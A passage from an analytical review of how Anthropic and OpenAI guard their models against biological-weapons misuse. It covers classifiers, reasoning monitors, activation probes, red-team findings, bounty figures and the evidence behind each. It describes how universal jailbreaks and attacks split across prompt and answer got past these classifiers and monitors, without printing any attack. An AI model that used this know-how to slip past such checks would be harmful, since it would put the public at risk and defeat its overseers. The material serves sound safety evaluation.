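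Anthropic acknowledges that someone could read the same words as requiring protection against unlikely routes too, or safeguards that never fail. It answers that the policy provides for monitoring and quick repairs, which would make little sense if the defences had to be perfect. This is a fair answer to the demand for perfection, but it is less convincing against a reading that is stricter than Anthropic's and still allows some failures. Safeguards could be a significant obstacle and still not meet the policy's separate requirement for red-teaming, or testing by simulated attackers. Those tests must show that attackers with realistic resources are "highly unlikely" to be able to consistently extract information that greatly increases their ability to cause catastrophic harm.

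After consulting biosecurity specialists, including some from the consultancy Deloitte and the non-profit SecureBio, Anthropic expected a novice attacker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Such a novice would need a universal jailbreak that leaves the answers detailed and correct. When Anthropic wrote its policy, such jailbreaks were easy to find online for most AI models. If the classifiers make them rare, and Anthropic fixes the system soon after one appears, most novices will not have one when they need it.

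Anthropic expects a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. "Publicly known" means someone could readily find it by searching the internet for terms like "jailbreak".

The share of days depends on how often jailbreaks appear and how long each one lasts. If a new one appears every *T* days on average and works for *D* days, and they do not overlap, then

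share of days with a jailbreak = *D* / *T*.

Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers in 1 to 10 days. The forecast would be consistent with a new jailbreak every 10 to 20 days if each lasted two days, or every 50 to 100 days if each lasted ten. A more fundamental weakness that called for a new type of defence could take weeks or months to fix, and a single one might last for all of the 36 to 73 days forecast for the year.

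The forecast is a judgement, and Anthropic has not published a count of days to compare it with. The company thought it very likely that it would notice if jailbreaks were available far more often than forecast and could then consider costlier defences. It also treats any period when the output classifiers are down and harmful questions get answered as somewhat worse than a period with a public jailbreak.

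A patient attacker could still get help even if no jailbreak works on most days. Under the forecast, they would have a working jailbreak on 9 to 18 days of a 90-day project, and they could ask dozens of questions on any one of those days. Stopping them would then depend on the jailbreak spoiling the answers, Anthropic noticing the account and closing it, or the important questions arising in the laboratory on days when no jailbreak worked. Anthropic emphasises repeated advice over a long period because of this last possibility, which is plausible for work that often fails in unexpected ways.

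An attacker could also find a jailbreak alone and keep it secret, or buy one. Anthropic thinks both are unlikely. A secret jailbreak works only until someone in the much larger group of testers and hobbyists finds it and gets it fixed, and a seller would have to avoid buyers who would report it for a reward. The 27-hour average, a rough guide to the effort a skilled tester needs, is short compared with a project lasting months, so the protection depends heavily on attackers lacking that skill.

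### Threats outside the argument

Anthropic admits that its protection is weaker against threats that need only a little guidance from the model, and against threats that take a route to a CBRN weapon other than the ones it chose to focus on.

The first exclusion is the more troubling because of Anthropic's own experiments. The company recognises that a novice might use the model briefly to work out a valuable plan, then carry it out over months without the model. It says it cannot be confident how likely this is, and its main analysis excludes threats that do not involve sustained use of the model. Yet the trials it used to assess the danger of Opus 4 tested this kind of short planning. Anthropic says participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, and those with an unguarded Claude 4 model, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors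 than those with only the internet.

If two days with the model improve a plan that much, a jailbreak that lasts two days could matter. Anthropic can reply that having a written plan is far from having a weapon, and that someone following the plan in a laboratory will run into problems it did not foresee. Evidence on that point was limited. In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory trial with eight people and basic procedures and found no sign that Claude helped. But all the participants did surprisingly well, including those without Claude, which suggests that hands-on skill may be less of a barrier than many people assume.

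The classifiers still run on short conversations, and Anthropic believes they reduce this risk as well. For a novice without a jailbreak, the same filter would apply to the first question as to the fiftieth. The admission concerns the days when a jailbreak works.

At launch, the second exclusion covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and any biological route outside the chosen set. Anthropic considers the chosen routes highly likely to account for most of the risk. This is the most important assumption, but outsiders cannot check it because the company keeps its detailed threat models internal. That secrecy is sensible, since it avoids giving anyone ideas. As Perrigo points out, the company also judges whether it has complied with its own voluntary policy.

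Anthropic also considered someone who asks only innocent-looking questions and pieces the forbidden information together from the answers. It thought this unlikely to work because it had designed the classifiers to catch such attempts. None of the tests it published before the release directly measured whether the classifiers caught them.

### Tests before release

Anthropic ran two kinds of tests on a near-final version of the classifiers. Coverage tests measured whether they recognised a wide range of hazardous biology, and robustness tests measured whether they still did so when someone disguised the request. In most of these tests, a question counted as blocked if the classifiers stopped either the prompt or the model's answer.

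| Test | Material | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Published questions on knowledge close to weapons work | 64.6% |
| VCT | Practical virology problems | 72.3% |
| Internal uplift trial | Requests and answers from a trial about planning a biological attack | 100% |
| Known jailbreaks | 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful biology questions | 99.7% |
| Past attacks | Attacks from earlier red-teaming that drew out at least half of an unguarded answer's detail | 98.3%, against 93.1% for the earlier system |

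The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public set of multiple-choice questions that measures hazardous knowledge. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers problems that virologists meet in the laboratory. Both tests omit the most dangerous material because publishing it would itself be a risk, so Anthropic did not expect to block every question in either set.

This makes both percentages hard to interpret. Anthropic presents them as evidence of coverage, and a classifier that let nearly everything through would be worrying. But many of the questions are ones a working virologist might reasonably ask, and at a 72.3% block rate on VCT, most of that virologist's requests for help with a difficult experiment would fail. Without a target for each test, or a list of which questions the classifiers should block, a higher score could reflect either better detection of weapons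 work or more interference with science.

The uplift trial resembles the threat more closely because its participants were trying to plan an attack. A score of 100% is ideal, but the trial covered one scenario, and participants with an unguarded model had no reason to disguise their questions.

For the robustness tests, a biology expert wrote 25 questions, and Anthropic applied known jailbreak techniques to them, leaving out any that made a question too complex for a helpful-only model to answer. This produced an average of about 400 versions of each question, or about 10,000 in total. The classifiers missed about 30 of these (0.3%). The misses could be scattered failures, or they could come from a few techniques that work reliably, which would be more serious because an attacker needs only one such technique.

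The new classifiers let through 1.7% of past attacks, compared with 6.9% for the prototype that had refused 44% of ordinary traffic. They did so even though they were meant to block far fewer legitimate requests, which suggests that better training data can make up for a good deal of caution. But the people who designed those attacks were working against an older system and had no chance to adapt to the new one. Testers who could adapt to a similar system found the four universal jailbreaks that Cunningham and colleagues report. A high score on a fixed collection of attacks is therefore poor evidence of how long a system will hold up against people who are still trying.

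### How much a jailbreak spoils the answers

Anthropic's argument can hold even if some jailbreaks succeed, because it depends partly on successful jailbreaks making the model less useful. The company tested this effect with one jailbreak that an expert had developed.

Anthropic recruited 24 people with a scientific or technical background but no experience in biology and divided them into three groups of eight. One group had only internet search, another had a helpful-only model, and the third had a guarded model with a tool that applied the jailbreak for them. Each participant had up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for acquiring a dangerous virus, and biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The helpful-only group did significantly better than the other two groups, and the difference between those two was not statistically significant.

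The jailbreak group had three days to finish instead of two because of early technical problems. If the extra day more than made up for the lost time, these participants had an advantage and still did no better than people using a search engine, which strengthens the result. With eight people in each group, though, the trial could easily miss a moderate benefit. Anthropic concludes only that this jailbreak greatly weakened the model and warns against assuming the same of other jailbreaks.

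Later measurements support that warning. Cunningham and colleagues tested Opus 4 on difficult science questions with four possible answers each. It scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one kind of jailbreak and 32.3% under another. Guessing would score about 25%, so the first jailbreak removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing and the second removed about 85%. An attacker who can choose between jailbreaks will prefer the one that reduces accuracy less, so the damage done by the least damaging jailbreak available matters more than the average.

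### Retraining after a jailbreak

The forecast of one day in five to ten also depends on blocking new jailbreaks quickly. When Anthropic learns of one, it uses a language model to write many variations on it and trains a new classifier to block them.

To test the method, Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from its earlier red-teaming and split them by date into two halves. It trained a classifier on variations of attacks from the first half and tested it on the second. This imitates real use, where the defender has seen only past attacks. The success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%, which in a half of about 8,000 prompts is a drop from roughly 880 successes to 42.

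The test probably overstates the method's benefit somewhat. Both halves came from the same red-teaming programme, so many of the later attacks may have been refinements of the earlier ones. The testers also wrote the later attacks before the retraining, so they had no reason to look for a way around it. Anthropic reports a smaller benefit against jailbreaks unlike those in the training data, and expects some future attacks to require different defences.

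Retraining made the classifier worse for biologists, raising the share of GPQA biology questions it wrongly blocked from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thinks this probably happened because the new classifier blocked more biology in general. If the variations on an attack in the training data are all about viruses, a classifier can reduce its training errors partly by becoming more likely to block any text about viruses.

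The change would barely show in the overall refusal rate. Suppose that one exchange in a thousand is a graduate-level biology question, and that the classifier blocks these questions at the same rate as those in GPQA. Of the 1,000 such questions in a million exchanges, it would block 179 before retraining and 215 afterwards, so biologists would see about a fifth more blocked questions. But the 36 extra blocks would raise the overall refusal rate by less than 0.004 percentage points, and a random sample of 5,000 exchanges would contain, on average, fewer than one of them.

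The effect could build up if Anthropic repaired a series of jailbreaks in the same subject and each repair made the classifier slightly more likely to flag questions about it. Anthropic proposes generating more harmless advanced biology for the training data. That fits what the prototype's designers found when they added wrongly blocked subjects to the permitted half of the constitution, but Anthropic did not report testing it here. The safest emergency repair therefore has two parts, one to block the attack and another to protect the legitimate questions closest to it. The second takes longer to get right because someone has to notice who is being wrongly blocked.

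Developers were already encountering the problem. In its advice on Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suggested that developers avoid biology where possible if their products didn't need it.

### Monitoring, rewards and exemptions

Anthropic has to find jailbreaks before it can fix them, so it added other safeguards alongside the classifiers. Offline monitoring can show how often the real-time system fails and how often it blocks legitimate users, although Anthropic notes that data retention limits and user privacy constrain this monitoring. Contractors also watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys. According to Perrigo, Anthropic removes users who consistently try to jailbreak the model.

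Anthropic also pays people to report weaknesses. Shortly before the launch, it invited selected researchers to attack unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025). That programme closed on 18 May, four days before the release of Opus 4, and the participants moved on to the new model. By then they had found one universal jailbreak. Perrigo reports that Anthropic paid $25,000 for it and fixed the weakness.

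Rewards in the continuing programme ranged from $1,500 to $26,000, depending on how widely a jailbreak worked and how good the answers were. Anthropic calculated that the top reward paid $520 an hour for someone who needed 50 hours. At the later tests' average of 27 hours, it would pay about $960 an hour. By March 2026 the maximum had risen to $35,000, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), which limits the programme to a set of harmful biology questions.

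Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed the weakness. These rules keep usable attacks away from the public, but they also prevent outsiders from counting the jailbreaks or measuring how long fixes took. Outsiders would need both numbers to check Anthropic's forecast.

The classifiers would interfere with some legitimate work however well Anthropic trained them, so from the start the company offered exemptions to vetted organisations, an early form of the access programmes that expanded in 2026. According to Anthropic, an organisation had to have an established relationship with the company, prove that it was legitimate, meet basic security requirements and have a record of following the usage policy. The exemption covered certain classifier actions, but not necessarily all of them. Anthropic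 continued to monitor the organisation's use and could turn the classifiers back on.

Exemptions let a company keep a strict classifier without losing the customers it affects most, but a malicious user might bypass the classifier by passing the vetting or stealing an approved customer's access key. Anthropic judged both unlikely because of its vetting, monitoring and search for leaked keys. The terms also favoured established institutions. A student, an independent researcher or a new company with no history at Anthropic could have an equally good reason to ask about viruses but be unable to qualify.

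These safeguards also had to cover every way people could access the model, including through other companies' cloud services. The policy required Anthropic to document this coverage, but the company kept the evidence internal. Some contractor traffic later turned out to have run without the classifiers.

### Narrow scope and the incentive to attack

Anthropic expects few public jailbreaks partly because, regardless of how strong the classifiers are, few people have a reason to defeat them. The company argues that the classifiers cover very few uses and that legitimate users who get blocked can ask for an exemption.

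The narrow scope of the May 2025 classifiers makes sense. Many people look for jailbreaks because they want help with something a model refuses, such as sexual fiction or malicious software. The classifiers did not cover those subjects, so a jailbreak for them had to overcome only the model's refusal training. If Anthropic had used the same classifiers for every subject, many more people would have tried to beat them, and a method published for writing erotica might also have worked for biological weapons.

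But people also attack safeguards for money, professional reputation or amusement. Almost 14,000 people tried the public challenge in February, and presumably very few of them wanted to make a chemical weapon. A reputation for being hard to break may attract the skilled people most likely to succeed. False positives also give people a reason to look for a way around the filter, such as a blocked biologist who doesn't qualify for an exemption or a programmer whose harmless encoded data triggers it.

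The claim is also in tension with Anthropic's reasoning about secret jailbreaks, which depends on many testers and hobbyists finding any weakness soon after an attacker does. If few people are looking, fewer jailbreaks will appear in public, but a secret one will probably last longer. Rewards are meant to resolve this by giving skilled people a reason to search and to report what they find only to Anthropic. The company planned to track how many people were taking part and whether jailbreaks were selling for more than it paid, and said it might raise its rewards or recruit more widely in response.

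Anthropic did not publish data on how many people were trying to beat its classifiers or why, so the size of the effect is unknown. Any benefit shrinks as the classifiers block more requests. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in 2026, it blocked almost all biology requests and, by its own account, sent them to a less capable model. This gave every biologist who wanted the better model's answer a reason to get past the classifier.

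## OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor, from July 2025

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses websites, runs code and carries out long tasks. OpenAI treated it as having High capability in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to capabilities much as Anthropic's policy does. A model reaches that level if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and chose the classification as a precaution.

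The new safeguards included two classifiers that work in sequence. The topic filter, a small, fast model, picks out anything related to biology. A reasoning model, which works through a question in writing before giving a verdict, then judges whether the answer belongs to a forbidden category. OpenAI had already put a reasoning monitor for biological and chemical threats on two earlier models, o3 and o4-mini, according to CADE's news item *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*. OpenAI used the agent's two classifiers again for GPT-5 in August.

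### The categories of biology

OpenAI worked with biosecurity experts to map the steps an attacker would need to take and where an AI system could help. Anthropic's threat model centred on novices, but OpenAI also planned for experts who wanted help with known biological threats. The main categories of its taxonomy are:

| Category | Content | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weaponization | Help with steps typical of real weapons work and unlikely to have a legitimate use | Refuse or block |
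| High-risk dual-use biology | Help that makes a real difference to designing, modifying, growing, stabilising or deploying an agent that replicates itself | Give no detailed, actionable help |
| Low-risk dual-use biology | General explanations that would not directly enable laboratory work | Allow |

These categories classify answers by their content, regardless of why the person asked. OpenAI acknowledges that the high-risk category includes work on vaccines and medicines, so the monitor can apply the policy correctly and still block a legitimate scientist. The company planned to give vetted organisations detailed answers in that category.

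OpenAI defines the taxonomy and the topic filter in terms of biology, although the High designation also covers chemistry. It does not say how much chemical-weapons content the two classifiers catch.

### From a flagged answer to a banned account

The classifiers run on all of the agent's traffic, checking the user's message, the agent's calls to outside tools, and the final answer in each turn. If a student asks for help with an essay on vaccines, the topic filter sends the exchange to the monitor, which finds only general explanation and allows the answer. If the answer contained working instructions for modifying a virus, the system would block it. OpenAI warns that forbidden material could still appear briefly in the agent's on-screen account of its progress, but thinks it would rarely be detailed enough to cause harm.

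OpenAI also scans conversations for users who seem to be seeking a biological weapon. Specialists in biological threats review their accounts, and OpenAI can ban them, try to stop them from returning under another name and, in extreme cases, notify the police. To test this process, the company ran it on two days of traffic from its own red-teamers. The process queued every active tester for human review, and staff banned their accounts. This is good evidence that the process catches persistent attackers, but it doesn't show how many innocent biologists would also be queued.

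Enforcement is harder when another company builds a product on OpenAI's model, because OpenAI sees that company's account and not the individual user. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced the safety identifier, a label that developers can attach to each user. OpenAI can then reject all future requests from one person without cutting off the whole product. If OpenAI sees repeated harmful requests, it recommends the label and may withdraw access from a developer who declines to use it. OpenAI also screens the traffic of customers whose contracts forbid it from storing their data.

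OpenAI says the classifiers cover all traffic to GPT-5's main reasoning model and its mini version, but does not say the same about the faster model that answers most questions in ChatGPT.

### How much each classifier catches

OpenAI reports each classifier's recall, the share of relevant material it flags, and its precision, the share of its flags that are correct.

| Classifier | Test material | Recall | Precision |
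|---|---|---|---|
| Topic filter | A sample resembling ordinary traffic | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Difficult biology exchanges | 83.8% | 64.7% |

OpenAI set the topic filter's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology content. At the measured rates, for every 100 items about biology, the filter passes 96 to the monitor, plus about 34 items on other topics. The 4 missed items matter more than the 34 false positives, because the monitor can still clear a false positive but never checks what the filter misses.

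The monitor's test was much harder. It included jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version and cases on the border between high-risk and low-risk biology. Biology experts labelled all of these by hand. The monitor missed about one forbidden item in six, and about one in three of its flags was wrong. Its recall is probably higher on ordinary traffic. Its precision there could be higher or lower, because the cases would be easier but forbidden content would be much rarer.

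In its test, OpenAI also counts a flag as correct when the monitor blocks a vaccine developer's request for detailed help with a virus, so the precision figure leaves out some of the legitimate work the monitor blocks.

As a rough estimate, the classifiers together would catch about 80% of forbidden answers (0.960 × 0.838) if their errors were independent and each answer were checked once. OpenAI also trained the agent to follow the taxonomy, and the agent responded safely to 87.9% of difficult prompts from red-teamers with relevant doctorates. Under the same assumptions, an unsafe answer would reach the user for about 2.4% of those prompts.

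The real figure could be higher, because a disguise that works on one layer may also work on another, or lower, because the monitor was tested on unusually hard cases and the system checks each turn more than once. The same arithmetic helps explain why OpenAI relies so much on bans. Someone who got three forbidden answers from the model would have a more than 99% chance of being flagged at least once, unless they had a jailbreak that reliably evaded the classifiers.

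OpenAI did not retest the classifiers before using them with GPT-5. A monitor's accuracy depends on the answers it classifies, and GPT-5's safe-completions training encourages partial answers to dual-use questions. More of GPT-5's answers may therefore fall near the border between allowed and disallowed content, where the monitor is least accurate.

### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, had the most access. OpenAI gave it helpful-only models, the monitor's written reasoning and unreleased versions of the safeguards. Over four rounds of testing and repair, it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched all seven.

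UK AISI then found several jailbreaks that got past GPT-5's own refusals without making its answers worse. The monitor flagged what they produced. One jailbreak evaded every layer of protection, and OpenAI was still fixing it when it published the system card.

OpenAI argues that anyone developing that jailbreak on the real product would have triggered many flags and eventually been banned. This is plausible for the person who discovers an attack, particularly because UK AISI could read the monitor's reasoning, which an ordinary attacker cannot do. Flags and bans offer less protection against someone who obtains another person's finished jailbreak, because the earlier flags would have been on the discoverer's account.

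FAR.AI, a research non-profit, spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT agent and found three weaknesses that defeated some layers but not all. It judged the agent more resistant than comparable models it had tested, but warned that the heavy reliance on monitoring could create a single point of failure. In a further 80 hours testing GPT-5, it found a possible way past the monitoring, though using it substantially reduced the quality of the answers.

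Nineteen biologists spent about 380 hours testing the developer version of GPT-5 and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI considered three practically useful for weapons work and concluded that the monitor would have blocked all three. On a public platform run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, participants made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 good reports. OpenAI sorted these reports into six kinds of jailbreak and reviewed ten examples of each. It found that the monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60 and that the other two were grading mistakes.

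Sixty examples of six methods are weaker evidence than sixty independent attacks, because examples of the same method tend to succeed or fail together. OpenAI's wording suggests that it ran the monitor on these answers afterwards, in which case the attackers could not adapt to the monitor.

A separate trial tested whether the guarded agent helped novices. Participants without a background in biology took a one-hour quiz on each of two dangerous agents. Average scores were 50.5% and 36.9% with ChatGPT agent, and 44.7% and 37.8% without any language model. OpenAI cites this result as evidence that people cannot easily assemble forbidden knowledge from harmless-looking answers. The result is reasonable evidence against a large benefit, but OpenAI designed the trial to detect only a large one. An hour is also much shorter than the weeks or months that OpenAI expects an attacker to need.

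### Filtering by topic or by harm

Anthropic later adopted two stages as well. Cunningham and colleagues point out that OpenAI's first stage detects a topic, whereas Anthropic's looks for jailbreak attempts.

Recognising biology is easier than recognising dangerous biology. Claiming to be developing a vaccine doesn't get an attacker past the topic filter, because vaccines are biology too. The attacker would have to hide the subject in both the request and the answer, which could work but may make the answer less useful. OpenAI has published no measure of its filter's recall on jailbreaks. A first stage trained on harmful exchanges can let an ordinary homework question through, but it has to recognise disguised harmful requests, including disguises missing from its training data.

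The compute cost depends on how much traffic reaches the expensive second stage. If biology makes up a share b of traffic, OpenAI's test results imply that

share escalated = b × 0.960 / 0.737 ≈ 1.3 × b.

Anthropic's two cascades escalated about 10% and 5.5% of traffic. OpenAI's filter would escalate more than 5.5% only if biology made up more than about 4.2% of its traffic, so a topic filter could be the cheaper first stage even though it escalates nearly all biology traffic. That advantage disappears for a subject as common as programming, where a topic filter would send a large part of all traffic to the monitor.

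The delay mainly affects people asking about biology. A reasoning model has to write out its analysis before giving a verdict, so it will usually be slower than a classifier that only produces a score. OpenAI sometimes shortens the wait by running its internal monitor while the user is already reading, according to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), its announcement of freely available models based on the same approach.

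The topic filter doesn't block anything itself, so the number of legitimate requests blocked depends on the monitor's errors. Almost every biology exchange reaches the monitor, where a harmless one can be blocked by mistake. In Anthropic's approach, the first stage can clear a harmless question so that it never reaches the second stage, which might misjudge it.

OpenAI's monitor is slower but easier to change. It takes the written policy as input each time it classifies an exchange, so OpenAI can change which biology content it permits faster than it could retrain a classifier. A similar change to Anthropic's constitution requires retraining.

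A model that reads the policy can still misapply it. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the internal monitor judged content against several policies at once and got every label right for 52.2% of the items. GPT-5's reasoning model scored 43.2%. The test was strict, since one wrong label failed the whole item, and OpenAI did not report a separate result for biology. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples could still outperform the freely available gpt-oss-safeguard models.

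OpenAI later added classifiers that use the model's internal activations and can intervene while it is writing, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Anthropic had also adopted this approach by then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained that model, released in September 2026, to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

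### The missing flag rate and compute cost

OpenAI's system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 do not include a flag rate or compute overhead for the biological safeguards. The nearest figure for false positives is 25 complaints about excessive caution from the 16 experts who tested the agent, but they were trying to extract dangerous material, not doing ordinary work.

OpenAI has disclosed that safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute in some launches, which would add about 19% to the compute used for everything else. That looks close to the 23.7% that Anthropic estimated for its chemical-weapons classifiers, but OpenAI's figure is a maximum and combines biology with the monitor's other subjects, including self-harm and generated images. OpenAI tends to use stricter policies and more compute at launch, then adjust the policies as it learns about the risks.

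Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a biologist is more likely to have an answer blocked in ChatGPT or in Claude, or which company spends more on protection. They also cannot fairly compare the strength of the classifiers, because OpenAI gives its 83.8% recall without a refusal rate on harmless conversations, a rate that Cunningham and colleagues set for most of their classifiers.

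## Cutting the compute cost, January 2026

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published Constitutional Classifiers++, a redesign of Anthropic's classifiers that used much less compute. They first merged the separate checks on prompts and answers into one, which appeared to make the system harder to break but took 50% more compute. They then cut that compute by a factor of 5.4 with a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive one. Replacing the lightweight classifier with a linear probe brought the total reduction to about 40-fold. A linear probe adds almost no compute because it only calculates a weighted sum of numbers that Claude already produces.

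Simple arithmetic explains most of the reduction in compute. The evidence that the system using the least compute is also the hardest to jailbreak is much weaker, because testers found few successful attacks on any version. In the same month, Google DeepMind described similar probes for its Gemini models and found that simple designs failed almost completely on very long prompts.

### Judging the answer with its prompt

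Attackers could get past Anthropic's separate input and output classifiers by spreading the harmful meaning across the prompt and the answer, so that each looked harmless alone. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier. It scores the prompt first, then scores the answer together with the prompt, in batches of tokens, as Claude writes it. The system stores the classifier's computation on the prompt, so the classifier doesn't reprocess a long conversation for every batch.

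The researchers' ordinary input classifier, fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku, worked well when they gave it the answer as well as the prompt, so they did not need a new kind of training. This took more compute because the old output classifier was smaller than Haiku, and now a Haiku-sized model had to process every token of every answer.

Testers working for rewards found two high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries to the new system, compared with 13 in 695,000 queries to the old one. An attack counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions. One of the two got answers to all eight and took 100 hours to find, while such attacks on the old system took an average of 27 hours.

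Testers found about half as many vulnerabilities per query in the exchange classifier, but they found only two, so the difference could be chance. If the two systems were equally hard to break and the 15 vulnerabilities fell at random among the queries, two or fewer would land in the smaller campaign about a quarter of the time. The systems also protected different models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although Cunningham and colleagues argue that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

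### The arithmetic of a cascade

An overlapping team had already worked out how to price a two-stage system. In the formula that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, published in 2025,

cost = c₁ + e × c₂,

c₁ is the cost of running the first stage on an exchange, c₂ is the cost of running the second stage, and e is the share of exchanges that the first stage escalates. They measure e on harmless traffic alone, because misuse is too rare to affect the bill.

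For the 2026 cascade, Cunningham and colleagues fine-tuned the second stage from Claude Haiku 4.5, a newer small model. The first stage was an internal model about a third as large that used about a third as much compute. They set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming. Many false positives were acceptable at this stage because a flag only sent the exchange to the second stage, which received about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses an average of 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share the researchers report.

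Most of the remaining cost therefore came from the first-stage model, which screened everything. Halving that model's cost would save 0.167 units, compared with 0.05 units from halving the escalation rate.

The formula also shows that cascading accounted for less than half of the 5.4-fold reduction in compute. It cut compute to 0.433 of what running the second stage on everything would use, a 2.3-fold reduction. The updated second-stage classifier used a third as much compute as the earlier exchange classifier, which Cunningham and colleagues take as a sign of how much their software improvements mattered. Multiplying 2.3 by 3 gives a 6.9-fold reduction, which is more than the reported 5.4. They don't explain the gap, but the inputs are approximate and the formula leaves out any fixed overheads.

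Testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, about the same rate as for the exchange classifier, and none of the five got the model to answer all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. The UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and FAR.AI all tested versions of Anthropic's system, but the footnote does not identify who succeeded. When testers in a reward programme find no universal jailbreak, that is therefore weak evidence that well-equipped specialists would also fail.

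### Reading Claude's activations

A language model processes each token through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Normally the model uses these to choose the next token and then discards them. Anthropic's probe reads them first and computes

z_t = W · ψ_t + b.

Here ψ_t is the list of activations at token *t* from all of the model's layers, W holds one learned weight for each activation, and b is a constant. The result z_t is a logit, where 0 means a 50% chance that the exchange is harmful, 3 means about 95% and −3 means about 5%.

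Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, the probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many. Adding a probe for another subject would also take very little computation, which affects how many kinds of harm a company can afford to cover.

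The researchers first trained a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human attackers whose work they had not used for training. When the probe used all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded, and it did worse with fewer layers. The all-layer probe beat the cascade's small first stage and almost matched the Haiku 4.5 classifier. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, although the researchers give no figure.

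A probe depends on one model's activations, so a company has to train a new probe for each new model it releases. This is a modest burden because the probe stopped improving after about a quarter of the available training data.

### Training for streamed answers

Like the 2025 output classifier, the probe must give a score after every token but is trained on a single label for each exchange. Cunningham and colleagues therefore changed ordinary training in two ways.

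They first average the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16.

If one token scores 8 and the 15 before it each score −1, the average over the 16-token window is (8 − 15) / 16, or about −0.4. The probe therefore triggers on a run of suspicious tokens but not on a single odd one. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens worked less well.

The other change concerns the loss:

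loss = Σ w_t × L(*y*, z̄_t), where w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s / τ).

L is the usual penalty for a wrong probability, given the label *y*, and both sums run over every position in the exchange that has a full window. The weights w_t add up to one, and most of the weight falls on the positions where the probe is most confident of harm. The temperature τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how concentrated the weight is on those positions.

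If the averaged scores at three points in an exchange are −4, −4 and 3, their weights are about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. The table compares the resulting loss with the loss under equal weights of one third.

| Illustrative exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Starts harmless and becomes harmful | 2.69 | 0.06 |
| Stays harmless, so the 3 is a false alarm | 1.03 | 3.04 |

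In the first exchange, the probe gave a low score to the harmless opening and a high score once the harm appeared, as its designers intended. Equal weights would still penalise the low score on the opening, because the whole exchange is labelled harmful. If harmful and harmless exchanges often begin in the same way, that penalty pushes the probe towards a probability of 50% on harmless openings. The loss Anthropic used for its 2025 output classifier had a similar effect, since it favoured predicting harm before it appeared.

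The second exchange shows why the loss should penalise the worst moment and not the average one. When a system streams its answers, one confident mistake is enough to stop a harmless answer. The loss also stays high if the probe scores a harmful exchange low throughout, because the weights add up to one wherever they fall.

Each change alone improved the probe on the recorded attacks, and the two together worked best. The combination also beat the 2025 loss, which blended the current score with the highest score so far.

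In use, the system replaces the sliding window with a running average,

a_t = α × z_t + (1 − α) × a_{t−1},

where α sets how quickly old scores fade. The software then has to store only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores. The probe therefore runs with a slightly different kind of smoothing from the one it trained with. Cunningham and colleagues did not try training with the running average, because the window already worked well.

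### The production system

The final system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe scores every exchange while Claude writes, and when its score crosses a threshold the system also runs a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5. It then combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, so an exchange that looked suspicious from the probe score alone now looks slightly more likely to be harmless. With a classifier score of −2, the final score would be 0.2. Neither score alone determines the result for an escalated exchange unless it is much more extreme than the other.

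Combining scores helps only if the two parts make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores correlated with each other, even though all of them were trained on similar data. On the recorded attacks, the probe and the Haiku classifier together did substantially better than either alone. The researchers chose the weights for combining the scores using the same attacks they tested on, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, but equal weights did nearly as well.

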